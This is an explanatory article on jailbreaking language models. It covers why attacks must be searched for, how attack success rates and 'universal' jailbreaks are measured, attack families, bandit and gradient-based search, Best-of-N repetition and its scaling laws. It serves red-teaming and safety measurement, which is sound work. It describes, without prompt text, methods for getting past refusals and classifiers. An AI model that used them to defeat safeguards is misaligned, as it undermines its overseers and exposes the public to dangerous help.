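# Why jailbreaks are found by trial and error, and why language models differ in resisting them

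## Safeguards, jailbreaks and three meanings of "universal"

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a language model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and they write by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Their developers try to keep them from helping with certain things, above all mass-casualty weapons and serious cyberattacks. Some users try to get that help anyway, and so do red-teamers, who attack a model to report its weak points.

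Nobody can yet calculate in advance which input will jailbreak which model, so attackers and red-teamers try candidates and keep the ones that work. The effort this takes varies enormously between models, and published accounts of it often seem to contradict one another. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the work of the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies observed that social media makes models look very easy to break, while some company papers make them look hard to break. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from loose use of the words "success" and "universal".

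### How a model comes to refuse, and what surrounds it

Developers first train a chat model only to continue text from an enormous collection, and at that stage it will continue a harmful text about as readily as any other. They then turn it into an assistant by training it to imitate sample conversations and to give the kinds of answers that people or other models rate highly. This later phase includes refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Developers train it on such requests paired with refusals, or reward it for declining, until a refusal becomes the most likely reply.

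The result is a tendency rather than a fixed rule. The model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text based on the input so far, and the software running it picks one according to those probabilities. This process doesn't check a list of banned topics, so an input that makes a refusal unlikely enough gets an answer, whatever the request.

Current models refuse most harmful requests, but not all. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results for the model's own replies, without the outer safeguards. On the most severe biology prompts in the test set, the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, avoided an unsafe answer 94.3% of the time. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, did so 95.8% of the time, but it also refused 8.3% of harmless biology requests, compared with 1.1% for Sol. A developer can usually get more refusals of harmful requests by accepting more refusals of harmless ones.

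Because refusal training leaves gaps, the larger developers run separate programs alongside the model. Classifiers screen inputs or outputs and block those they flag as harmful. On GPT-5.6, a fast classifier first checks whether a message touches a sensitive subject. If it does, a slower model reasons about OpenAI's policy to determine whether to block the reply. On deliberately hard test cases, this two-step monitor caught 94.8% of the biology material it should have caught and 80.6% of the cybersecurity material. Sol also has a monitor that reads the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause the reply while another check runs. Automated systems also look for suspicious patterns in an account, which OpenAI may then restrict or ban.

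OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two do not fail on the same inputs. If each layer independently missed 5% of harmful requests, one in 400 would get past both. That figure applies to average requests, but attackers look for inputs on which both layers fail.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes another precaution, a "safety margin". Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attack that barely gets past them tends to reach only routine work. The drawback is that the classifiers also block some ordinary users' innocent coding questions. According to the same announcement, Claude Fable 5, which is for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which is for a small group of trusted partners, are the same model, but Fable 5 has more safeguards. When testers report how well "a model" resists jailbreaks,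 they usually mean the model together with its safeguards.

Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download, run and alter their weights (the numbers set during training). Whoever runs such a model can leave out the classifiers. Basic techniques can also cheaply remove the trained refusals, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

How a model handles a plain harmful request is a poor predictor of how it handles a jailbreak. In *Security Stress Test*, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, on high-risk requests. The model refused every request made directly, but three attack strategies succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every subject area.

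### Families of attack

Most jailbreaks draw on a few broad families:

- Role-play sets the request inside a fiction or gives the model a character to act.
- Disguise puts the request into a code, an unusual script, a rarely used language or an image.
- False authority presents the request as coming from someone entitled to ask, or as something policy allows.
- Long conversations approach the request by degrees, or build on the model's own earlier answers.
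- Machine-optimised strings are pieces of text, often meaningless to a reader, that a program has tuned to make a compliant answer more likely.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) presents a finer taxonomy, developed alongside an organised red-teaming challenge, and its project page lists 50 techniques in seven families. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI's comparison of commercial models, uses 67 techniques. It treats each technique as a building block and tests variants, each of which is a fully specified combination of blocks. One block in a variant may carry the request, while another, such as an encoding, puts it into a form that appeared less often in the model's refusal training or that an outside filter fails to read.

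An attacker's options also depend on how much of the system they can see. Anyone attacking an open-weight model has white-box access, meaning they can see its weights and internal activity and compute which changes to an input push the model towards compliance. Users of a closed commercial model have black-box access, meaning they see only its replies. Testers sometimes get something in between. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the UK institute "grey box" access: the exact wording of the policy, the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in.

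A static attack is fixed in advance, while a dynamic attack changes in response to what the target does. Timm and colleagues count an attack as static if it uses no feedback from the target. This includes a text that another language model has rewritten once without seeing the target's reply, and a scripted series of messages sent regardless of the answers. The distinction matters a lot for well-defended models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) ran four families of automated attack over 7,826 harmful requests. Static disguises almost never worked, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated tries.

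### What counts as success

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. An attack that works on 30 of 120 requests has an ASR of 25%. A human or machine judge has to decide whether each answer counts as harmful, and this is the difficult part of measuring ASR.

The crudest judges search the reply for stock refusal phrases and count any reply without them as a success. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) point out in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that a reply can contain neither a refusal nor useful information. This matters in practice because some jailbreaks make the model markedly less competent. Angell and colleagues instead use a language model as judge, which scores each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

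Timm and colleagues are stricter, requiring an answer to pass three automated checks: whether it complies, whether it stays on the subject, and whether it contains enough of the harmful content that a full answer would hold. When they compared the verdicts with human labels on 600 attempts, 89.0% matched. The checks wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed attacks and wrongly rejected 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

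Those two error rates distort results differently depending on how easily the target model is jailbroken. If the rates are the same for every target and 40 answers in 100 are real jailbreaks, the judge will undercount them, flagging about 32. If only one answer in 100 is real, the judge will flag about three, and most of those will be mistakes. Checking apparent successes a second time is therefore most valuable for the most resistant models. The red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 did this by having three judge models vote on each apparent success. Error rates can also vary by subject and type of attack. Timm and colleagues' judge missed 33% of real jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, and MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, found that a judge's overall score can hide poor performance on particular families of attack.

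Even a perfect judge leaves the question of how many answers to look at. Since the software picks fragments by probability, the same input can bring a refusal on one try and full compliance on the next. Angell and colleagues sample ten answers to each input, score them s₁ to s₁₀, and compute two numbers:

strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

success = the highest of s₁, s₂, …, s₁₀

An attack that gets nine refusals, each scoring 0, and one detailed answer scoring 0.9 has a strength of 0.09 and a success of 0.9. Another attack that gets ten middling answers, each scoring 0.6, has a strength and a success of 0.6. The second attack ranks much higher on strength, but the first ranks higher on success. Angell and colleagues count an attack as having worked on a target when its highest score reaches 0.5, so both attacks count. A tester who sampled only one answer would dismiss the first attack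 nine times in ten.

Which number matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants one document can ask ten times and keep the best reply, but one who uses a model for a long hacking operation, which OpenAI expects to take dozens to hundreds of exchanges, needs a jailbreak that works nearly every time.

### Universal across requests, models and time

In most current reports, a universal jailbreak is one that works on many different harmful requests to one model. The UK institute defines it as a jailbreak that works across a range of malicious requests "for a given model". OpenAI's definition adds that the attacker need not redesign the attack for each request. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, a public bug bounty of about 100,000 attempts on Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak and two that each worked on only one task. In a draft scale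 for rating how serious a jailbreak is, Anthropic treats universality as a matter of degree, based on how many distinct tasks the same technique works on.

People outside the field often take "universal" to mean that an attack works on every model. "Cross-model attack" is a clearer name for an attack that works unchanged on models from several developers. A universal jailbreak isn't necessarily a cross-model attack, and a cross-model attack may work for only a narrow set of requests.

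Jailbreaks often don't last, even though "universal" can also suggest permanence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 found one that initially got past all the safeguards on 10% of a set of hacking tasks. After further work on the safeguards, the figure fell to zero. For its next model, OpenAI ran regression tests to make sure that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing still failed, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

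The UK institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. This is consistent with the fact that no published attack works on every model, for every request, for long, because each system can be vulnerable to some attack without any single attack working on all of them. The institute's record covers only the systems it had tested by then, so it doesn't guarantee that a universal jailbreak will be found in the next one. At the end of June 2026 Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though it thought full robustness "probably impossible" for any model.

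Even within the one-model sense, testers define "universal" differently. The UK institute's published definition has no percentage in it. The institute instead stresses that its jailbreaks draw out answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if its ASR exceeds 75% in at least one of five subject areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each area has 72 requests, so an attack tested on all 72 must work on at least 55. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* explains that they count by area because the areas match different kinds of attacker. People who write ransomware, for example, seldom build bombs.

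A threshold makes results comparable between models, but it classifies some attacks oddly. Under this rule, an attack that works on 80% of cyber requests and on nothing else is universal, while one that works on 70% of requests in all five areas is not, although many attackers would prefer the second. The UK institute's wording avoids such cases, but outsiders can't tell how wide "a range" has to be. In at least one case it was very wide. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied.

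How testers search for jailbreaks probably affects their results more than how they define "universal". Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol in any area, while the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. FAR.AI had written its 1,500 variants before the test began and sent them through the ordinary commercial interface. The institute's testers could see the classifiers' verdicts during testing and adjust their attacks.

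## Why a working attack has to be searched for

FAR.AI and the UK institute searched in different ways, but neither could work out a jailbreak from first principles. Someone attacking ordinary software often can work out the attack once they have found a bug. Suppose a program copies a user's name into a space meant for 64 characters and never checks the name's length. Someone who reads the code can see the mistake, work out which longer name would overwrite something important, and expect that name to work on other copies of the same version. Finding the bug may still take a lot of trial and error, since one common method is to feed a program random inputs until it crashes.

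A language model has no line of code that determines which requests it refuses. Refusal training fits the model to a set of examples, and its behavior on every other input is a by-product of that training. Even the developer has no record of which harmful requests the model will still answer, or it would add examples of them to the training.

### Two reasons refusal training leaves gaps

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two explanations for the gaps, one of which they called competing objectives. On most inputs, a model's training to continue text and follow instructions doesn't conflict with its refusal training. An attacker looks for an input on which a refusal would break some harmless-looking instruction, or would be a very unlikely continuation of the text so far. On such an input, some of the model's training favours refusing and some favours complying,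 and the model sometimes complies.

The other explanation is mismatched generalisation, where refusal training covers less than the model's abilities do. The model learns codes, rare languages and odd formats from its enormous body of training text, but the refusal examples cover a much narrower range of inputs. It may therefore be able to follow a request in a form that its refusal training did not cover.

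Wei and colleagues couldn't look inside the closed models they were studying, so they tested these ideas indirectly. They built attacks on each principle and compared some of them with near-copies that ought to fail. One attack told GPT-4 to begin its reply with words that a refusal would be unlikely to follow, and GPT-4 gave harmful answers to seven of 32 requests (22%). When the attack dictated a plain greeting instead, it gave harmful answers to two (6%). These numbers are small, but other comparisons pointed the same way. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on one of these ideas, mismatched generalisation, and tests whether techniques that a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination.

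The two explanations suggest what kind of input to try, but they help much less in picking one that will work. Wei and colleagues also tested four popular prompts from a website where people shared jailbreaks, all of them role-plays that exploit competing objectives. On GPT-4, one worked on 75% of the requests, two on about half, and one on none. The prompt that did best on GPT-4 worked on 97% of requests to the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and on none to Claude v1.3. Claude refused even a harmless request inside such a prompt, so Anthropic had apparently trained it against harmful role-play, which an outsider could learn only by trying the prompts.

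That training had blocked one way of attacking the models but not others. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each of the three models, so an attacker who tried them all would have succeeded every time. The models date from 2023, so the percentages don't apply to current ones, but explaining why jailbreaks exist is still different from predicting which one will work.

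### The model still has to understand the request

An attack has to get past the safeguards and still be readable to the model. Refusal training or a classifier is less likely to cover a stranger disguise, but the model is also less likely to be able to read it. When Wei and colleagues put requests into a standard computer encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a harmful answer to 3% of them. The rate was low because the model often couldn't decode the request, not because its safeguards were good. The outcome was unclear in 91% of cases, mostly for this reason. GPT-4 could decode the requests, and it gave harmful answers to 34%.

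Even a model that understands the request may answer it badly. Nobody can easily mark a set of bomb instructions, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used questions with known answers. They made models refuse school mathematics or biology, jailbroke them, and checked whether the answers were still right. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's accuracy that the attack destroys:

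jailbreak tax = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀

Here A₀ is the model's accuracy before anyone made it refuse, and A₁ is its accuracy on the questions it answers once jailbroken. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, originally got 93.9% of a set of grade-school maths problems right. The attack that reduced accuracy most, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies, had a tax of 91%, so the jailbroken model got only about 8% of the questions it answered right.

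Other attacks barely reduced accuracy. Filling the input with examples of a model complying was one of these, but it got past the refusals on fewer than 20% of the biology questions. Across the eight attacks, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy. They also found that the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, lost about as much accuracy as the versions with 8 and 70 billion.

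*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should no longer count on the elaborate attacks needed against strong safeguards to spoil the answers they obtain. The Anthropic team applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from bug bounties and expert red-teamers, to five Claude models and tested the jailbroken models on five sets of harmless biology questions. For each jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length.

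Much of the difference between models comes from how well they can decode the request. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks hide it in a cipher, and the stronger models can decode ciphers that Haiku can't. Jailbreaks also reduce performance less when an attacker wants a fact than when the request needs reasoning or a longer project. Averaged over the models, the loss was 12.0% on the question set that needs the least reasoning and 21.8% on the one that needs the most. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%.

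The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A second model that rewrites a question can lose or distort part of it, and even a more capable target model can't recover that part, whereas a cipher preserves the whole question for any model that can decode it. Zhu and colleagues also measured the best of ten attempts at phrasing, which lowers the tax. Their study is probably the better guide to current models, though it covers only one developer's models and assumes that results on harmless questions also hold for harmful ones.

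A working jailbreak is still hard to find when the tax is smaller, because the attack must also get past the safeguards. Zhu and colleagues tested their jailbreaks on 25 harmful biology requests against the classifier that protects three Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks almost never got through. Some complex ciphers got through between 52% and 92% of the time, but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. The runner-up got through 84% of the time on two of the three models and reduced accuracy by 10% to 14%.

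Only Boundary Point Jailbreaking did well on both counts on all three models. It got through at least 92% of the time and reduced the quality of the models' answers by less than 5%. It is also the clearest example of a jailbreak found by search. A program with black-box access keeps adjusting a piece of text placed in front of the request until the classifier lets the request through. The program doesn't change the request itself, which may be why the model answers it so well.

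### People, programs and agents

People did most of the early searching by hand. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. The group included research scientists, a penetration tester (someone paid to break into clients' computer systems), an artist and a worker at a cannabis farm. Most attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity, for fun, or because they worried about what the technology might do. Some also wanted a job in the field or enjoyed the attention their screenshots got online.

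Few of them worked from a theory. One described "throwing stuff at a wall, seeing what sticks", and Inie and colleagues made this "alchemist mindset" part of their definition of the activity. Another described "a sort of a trance state of trial and error" that could accidentally last an hour or two. Most people outside the professional teams spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. They shared discoveries on Twitter, Reddit and Discord and modified each other's prompts, but most kept no organized record of what they had tried. One professional team started with an academic framework of attack algorithms, then went "back to square one" and did what the Twitter users were doing.

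Experience helped guide the search, though. One interviewee had worked with the models long enough to rely on "snap judgments about what techniques will work". From the interviews, Inie and colleagues listed 12 strategies and 35 techniques, including asking the model for another reply. The interviews took place when models were far easier to break, and they covered people who shared their work openly and said they meant no harm, so criminals may well work differently.

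People continued to search for attacks by hand after that period. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, write that experts using "creative trial-and-error" routinely do better than existing automated attacks. In their tests of published defences, more than 500 people took part in a contest and found successful attacks in every scenario, including those where a fixed set of known attacks had failed completely.

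A program can also do the trial and error, and record the results better than a person would. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, asked how well someone with no expertise could do by choosing among 70 known jailbreaks. They treated the choice as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Each pull gives information about only one machine, so the gambler has to divide the money between learning which machine is best and playing it.

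Here each known jailbreak is a machine, and its odds depend on the target model. The program typically starts with no preference. It picks a jailbreak, applies it to a harmful request and scores 1 if a judge finds the answer harmful or 0 if not. It then updates its preferences, so that jailbreaks that have worked tend to come up more often. The usual yardstick is regret:

regret = ASR of the best single jailbreak − ASR of the program's choices

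The "best single jailbreak" is the one a tester would pick after trying all 70 on each of the 9,036 practice requests, which would take more than 630,000 attempts. The program makes only one attempt per request, and with a suitable algorithm its regret shrinks towards zero as the practice set grows.

On 15 open-weight models, the best of these programs beat random choice by 37 percentage points. When it could try five jailbreaks on each request, the best average success rate was 97%. A jailbreak that was among the best across the 15 models worked on only 6% of requests to gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, while the program's choices worked on 49%. An attacker choosing jailbreaks by reputation would have missed the ones that suited gpt-oss-20b.

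Shukla and colleagues also showed how too little testing can mislead. Trying all 70 jailbreaks on just 129 requests and then choosing one takes about as many attempts as the program makes. For one Llama model, they looked for an order of requests that would make this shortcut fail, and found one easily. The jailbreak chosen this way worked on 5.1% of the test requests, while a bandit program given the same order reached 67.2%.

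These models were mostly easy to attack, and gave harmful answers to about 44% of the test requests even without a jailbreak. Attacks on Grok, a closed model, succeeded 21% of the time when they used preferences learned on a Llama model. A bandit program is also limited to jailbreaks that someone has already found. AI agents can now invent some attacks themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working in a loop devised, mostly by recombining earlier ideas, attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 published ones.

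### Searching with full access to the weights

Limited access may not explain all of this guesswork. An attacker with white-box access can compute a gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would alter the chance of compliance, but may still have to search for a working attack.

For images, the gradient leads almost directly to a working attack. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) attacked small open models that accept pictures along with text. They followed the gradient to alter the pictures until the models produced abusive text the researchers had chosen, and they succeeded every time. This method suits images because an attacker can change a pixel's colour very slightly, check the gradient again and take another small step.

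An attacker can't adjust text in small steps, because a model reads fragments from a fixed list and there is nothing halfway between one fragment and the next. The attacker can use the gradient to pick out fragments that look worth swapping, but has to make a swap and run the model to find out whether it helped. Carlini and colleagues measured how often the optimisers of the time failed to find inputs that worked. Using GPT-2, an old and small model, they first found inputs by brute force that produced a particular unlikely output, so every test had at least one solution. The best optimiser solved only 11% of the tests, and 31% when it could change ten times as much text.

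Optimisers have improved since then, but they still search. Nasr and colleagues call gradient-based attacks on text "still unreliable", because "small changes in wording can cause large, unpredictable shifts in model behavior". They note that one widely used optimiser takes 500 steps, with 512 queries to the model at each step, to produce a single short string. That is 256,000 queries for a string that may not work. *Claudini* tested attacks on an open-weight OpenAI model that acts as a safety filter, giving every method full access to the model's weights and the same computing budget. The best published method succeeded on 19 of 40 test requests, and the best method devised by an agent on 32.

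An attacker with full access to a model can search in a more informed way, but still has to search. This gives developers little protection against a patient attacker. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences by tailoring their attacks to each one and using a lot of computing power, and most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. In the original tests of most of these defences, reported success rates were close to zero.

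Anyone who has a model's weights can also avoid the search by training the refusals away. When Nikolić and colleagues did this to their Llama models, the answers stayed about as accurate as before. Outsiders can't do this to a model whose developer keeps the weights private, so they have to find an input that works.

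## How repeated attempts raise the chance of success

An attacker who can't work out a successful input in advance can keep trying. Because a model's replies vary from one try to the next, a request it almost always refuses may get an answer if the attacker sends it often enough.

### One request, many attempts

Suppose each attempt at a request has the same probability p of success, whatever happened on earlier attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and

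chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt independently has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 1%, this is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. A run of refusals therefore proves little. Even if p is 3%, 100 attempts will all be refused about one time in 20, so a tester who sees 100 refusals in a row can't confidently rule out a 3% chance per attempt, let alone a 0.1% chance.

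The usual measure of what persistence achieves is ASR@N, the share of harmful requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. ASR@1 is the ordinary single-attempt rate. When requests differ in p, ASR@N is the average of the formula over all of them. Here is the calculation for an imaginary test set of four requests:

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
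| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Average (ASR@N) | 3% | 19% | 43% | 68% | 91% |

For any one of these requests, a hundredfold increase in attempts takes success from unlikely to nearly certain. The average success rate rises much more slowly because the hard requests keep failing long after the easy ones have succeeded. If all four requests had the average 2.8% chance of success per attempt, the average chance of succeeding within 100 attempts would be 94% instead of 43%.

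Results on real models show the same slowing. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities*, automated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 working as an agent succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. Anthropic has since replaced that model. If every attempt had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The formula applies only loosely because the attacks adapted as they went, but the shortfall at 100 attempts suggests that some targets were far harder than others.

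### Best-of-N jailbreaking and the power law

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attack that relies almost entirely on repeated attempts. A program makes small random changes to a request, keeping it readable, and sends each new version to the model until a judge finds a harmful answer or the budget runs out. The attack needs only black-box access and doesn't use failed attempts to guide later ones.

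Hughes and colleagues ran it on 159 harmful requests. Asked once in plain words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of them. With 100 varied attempts per request the figure was 41%, and with 10,000 it was 78%. GPT-4o reached 89% with 10,000. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but later work has kept returning to the shape of the curve. Across many models, it roughly fitted a power law:

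−log(ASR@N) ≈ a × N^(−b)

The numbers a and b depend on the model and the kind of input. When ASR@N is close to 100%, the left-hand side is almost equal to the share of requests that have resisted every attempt so far, so this share shrinks by the same factor each time N grows tenfold. With b = 0.3, for example, it halves. Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts and forecast the final success rate, after 7,200 or 10,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

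This result was slightly odd, because the chance that N attempts at a single request all fail falls exponentially with N, which is much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained it using the same data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They confirmed that each request follows an exponential curve, and proved that the average follows a power law when enough requests have a tiny p. For an exponent of b, the distribution of p must behave like p^(b−1) near zero.

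Their explanation also accounts for an exception, the small Llama 3 8B, on which the success rate rose faster than any power law. Best-of-N broke every request within the budget, so no group of very hard requests slowed the average down.

### The Beta law

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used this idea to predict the result of a long attack from a short one. They assume that p varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, set its shape:

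density of p ∝ p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

If α is below 1, the curve rises steeply towards p = 0, meaning many requests are very hard. A larger β makes easy requests rarer.

The share of requests that survive N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only raises the exponent of (1 − p) by N, so the calculation is the usual Beta integral with β + N in place of β. Dividing by the original integral gives

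1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+N) / Γ(α+β+N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large N the second bracket is close to N^(−α), so

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Feng and colleagues used α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. With these values, ASR@1 is the average of p, which is α/(α+β) = 0.4/4.4, or about 9%. The first bracket is Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) ≈ 1.69. After 100 attempts, N^(−α) is about 0.158, so every attempt has failed for about 27% of requests (1.69 × 0.158), and ASR@100 is about 73%. After 1,000 attempts, ASR is about 89%. If every request had the same 9% chance per attempt, 99.99% of requests would already have succeeded within 100 attempts.

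Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the surviving share by 10^(−α), about 0.4 in this example, so a larger α means faster progress for the attacker. (One passage in the paper reverses this relationship, but the formula is clear.) For success rates near 100%, the law matches that of Hughes and colleagues, with α corresponding to their b.

To test the law, Feng and colleagues made 100 attempts at each of 159 requests, estimated α from the number of successes on each, and predicted ASR@1000. Their preferred version starts from the measured rate at n attempts and uses the law only to extend it:

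ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Across 12 combinations of three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges, the Beta law's predictions missed the true success rate by an average of 1.66 percentage points. The baseline, which puts each request's observed success rate straight into the formula for a single request, missed by 12.04 points. It does badly because it assigns p = 0 to any request with no successes in 100 attempts, which implies that the request will never succeed. For Best-of-N on GPT-4.1-mini with one of the judges, the true rate was 92.6%, while the Beta law predicted 89.4% and the baseline 77.2%.

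That is good accuracy for a tenth of the work, although two models are a narrow test. The fitted values also apply only to a particular combination of requests, attack, model and judge, so a tester can't reuse them for a new set of requests. The Beta distribution gives no request exactly zero chance of success, so the law assumes that ASR@N approaches 100% for any model as N grows. No finite test can distinguish a request that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in a million attempts.

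### Rankings depend on the number of attempts

An attack that is weaker on the first attempt can be stronger after 20. In Feng and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1-mini, Best-of-N at first succeeded less often than an attack in which a specially trained model writes text to add to the request. By 15 attempts it succeeded more often, and by 1,000 it had worked on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other attack, according to one of the judges. Best-of-N had a small chance of success on nearly every request, so repeating it helped. The other attack probably had a good chance on some requests and almost none on others, in which case repeating it would help little.

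*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal when 11 attacks were each given the same number of calls to the target. On Llama-3.1-8B, an attack in which a second model explores and refines different wordings had a success rate of 60.5% after five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. The paper recommends publishing the whole curve of success against calls, because a single point can mislead.

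Published comparisons of jailbreaks have often ignored the number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss a well-known paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack had 392 answers per request to choose from, while the older one had a single answer. Over 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance of success per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success.

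Simply repeating a request can also work as well as many jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, an old Meta model with a reputation for safety, 50 times each. They used a high temperature, a setting that makes the model pick unlikely fragments of text more often. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, and many of the supposedly harmful requests were fairly innocent, so the 83% is weak evidence of danger. Still, a jailbreak tested with 50 tries should have to beat 50 plain repetitions of the request.

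In a related experiment on two Llama 2 models, the success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 20% over most temperature settings, while the rate for the best of 49 answers rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed and raised others from practically no chance of success to a slight one. Those small increases barely affect the average, but they make at least one success in 49 attempts much more likely.

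### A model in which the exponent drifts

Researchers disagree about whether the power law holds for very long attacks. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) report in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that it can break down when the attacker adds machine-optimised text to the request. On weaker models, such as Llama-3.2-3B, the surviving share then falls exponentially once N is large enough. They suggest that a strong attack gives even the safest requests some minimum chance of success, so no nearly impossible requests remain. On a stronger OpenAI model, the power law held under attack.

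Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that there was never a fixed exponent to begin with. The paper borrows a picture from physics, in which a particle sits in a dip and needs a large enough random kick to escape. Here the dip is refusal, and the barrier around it has two parts. One part, A, belongs to the request and stays the same however the attacker varies it. The other, H, changes at random with each variation. The chance that one answer to one variation is harmful is

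p = e^(−(A + H/T))

where T is the temperature. At T = 1, a total barrier of 2.3 means a 10% chance, 4.6 means 1% and 6.9 means 0.1%.

Five numbers then describe a language model: the average and spread of A across requests, the average and spread of a second quantity that sets how high H tends to be for each request, and the correlation between A and that second quantity. Averaging over variations gives each request a combined barrier. These barriers roughly follow a bell curve, which has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does. So as N grows, the attacker runs out of hard requests sooner than a power law predicts, and the exponent increases roughly with the logarithm of N.

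Biroli tested this on five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The main experiment used 100 variations of each request and 300 answers to each variation. Biroli made most of the variations by adding random noise to the numbers encoding the text, which requires white-box access. A check with the character-level changes of Best-of-N supported the same structure. A separate run on two of the models, with 10,000 variations and one answer to each, tested predictions from the main experiment. The exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred, with no sign of settling. On the two models, the barrier model's predictions of the surviving share were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta law.

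The fitted values differ considerably between models. The last column below shows the chance that a single attempt succeeds on a typical request, calculated from the average combined barrier.

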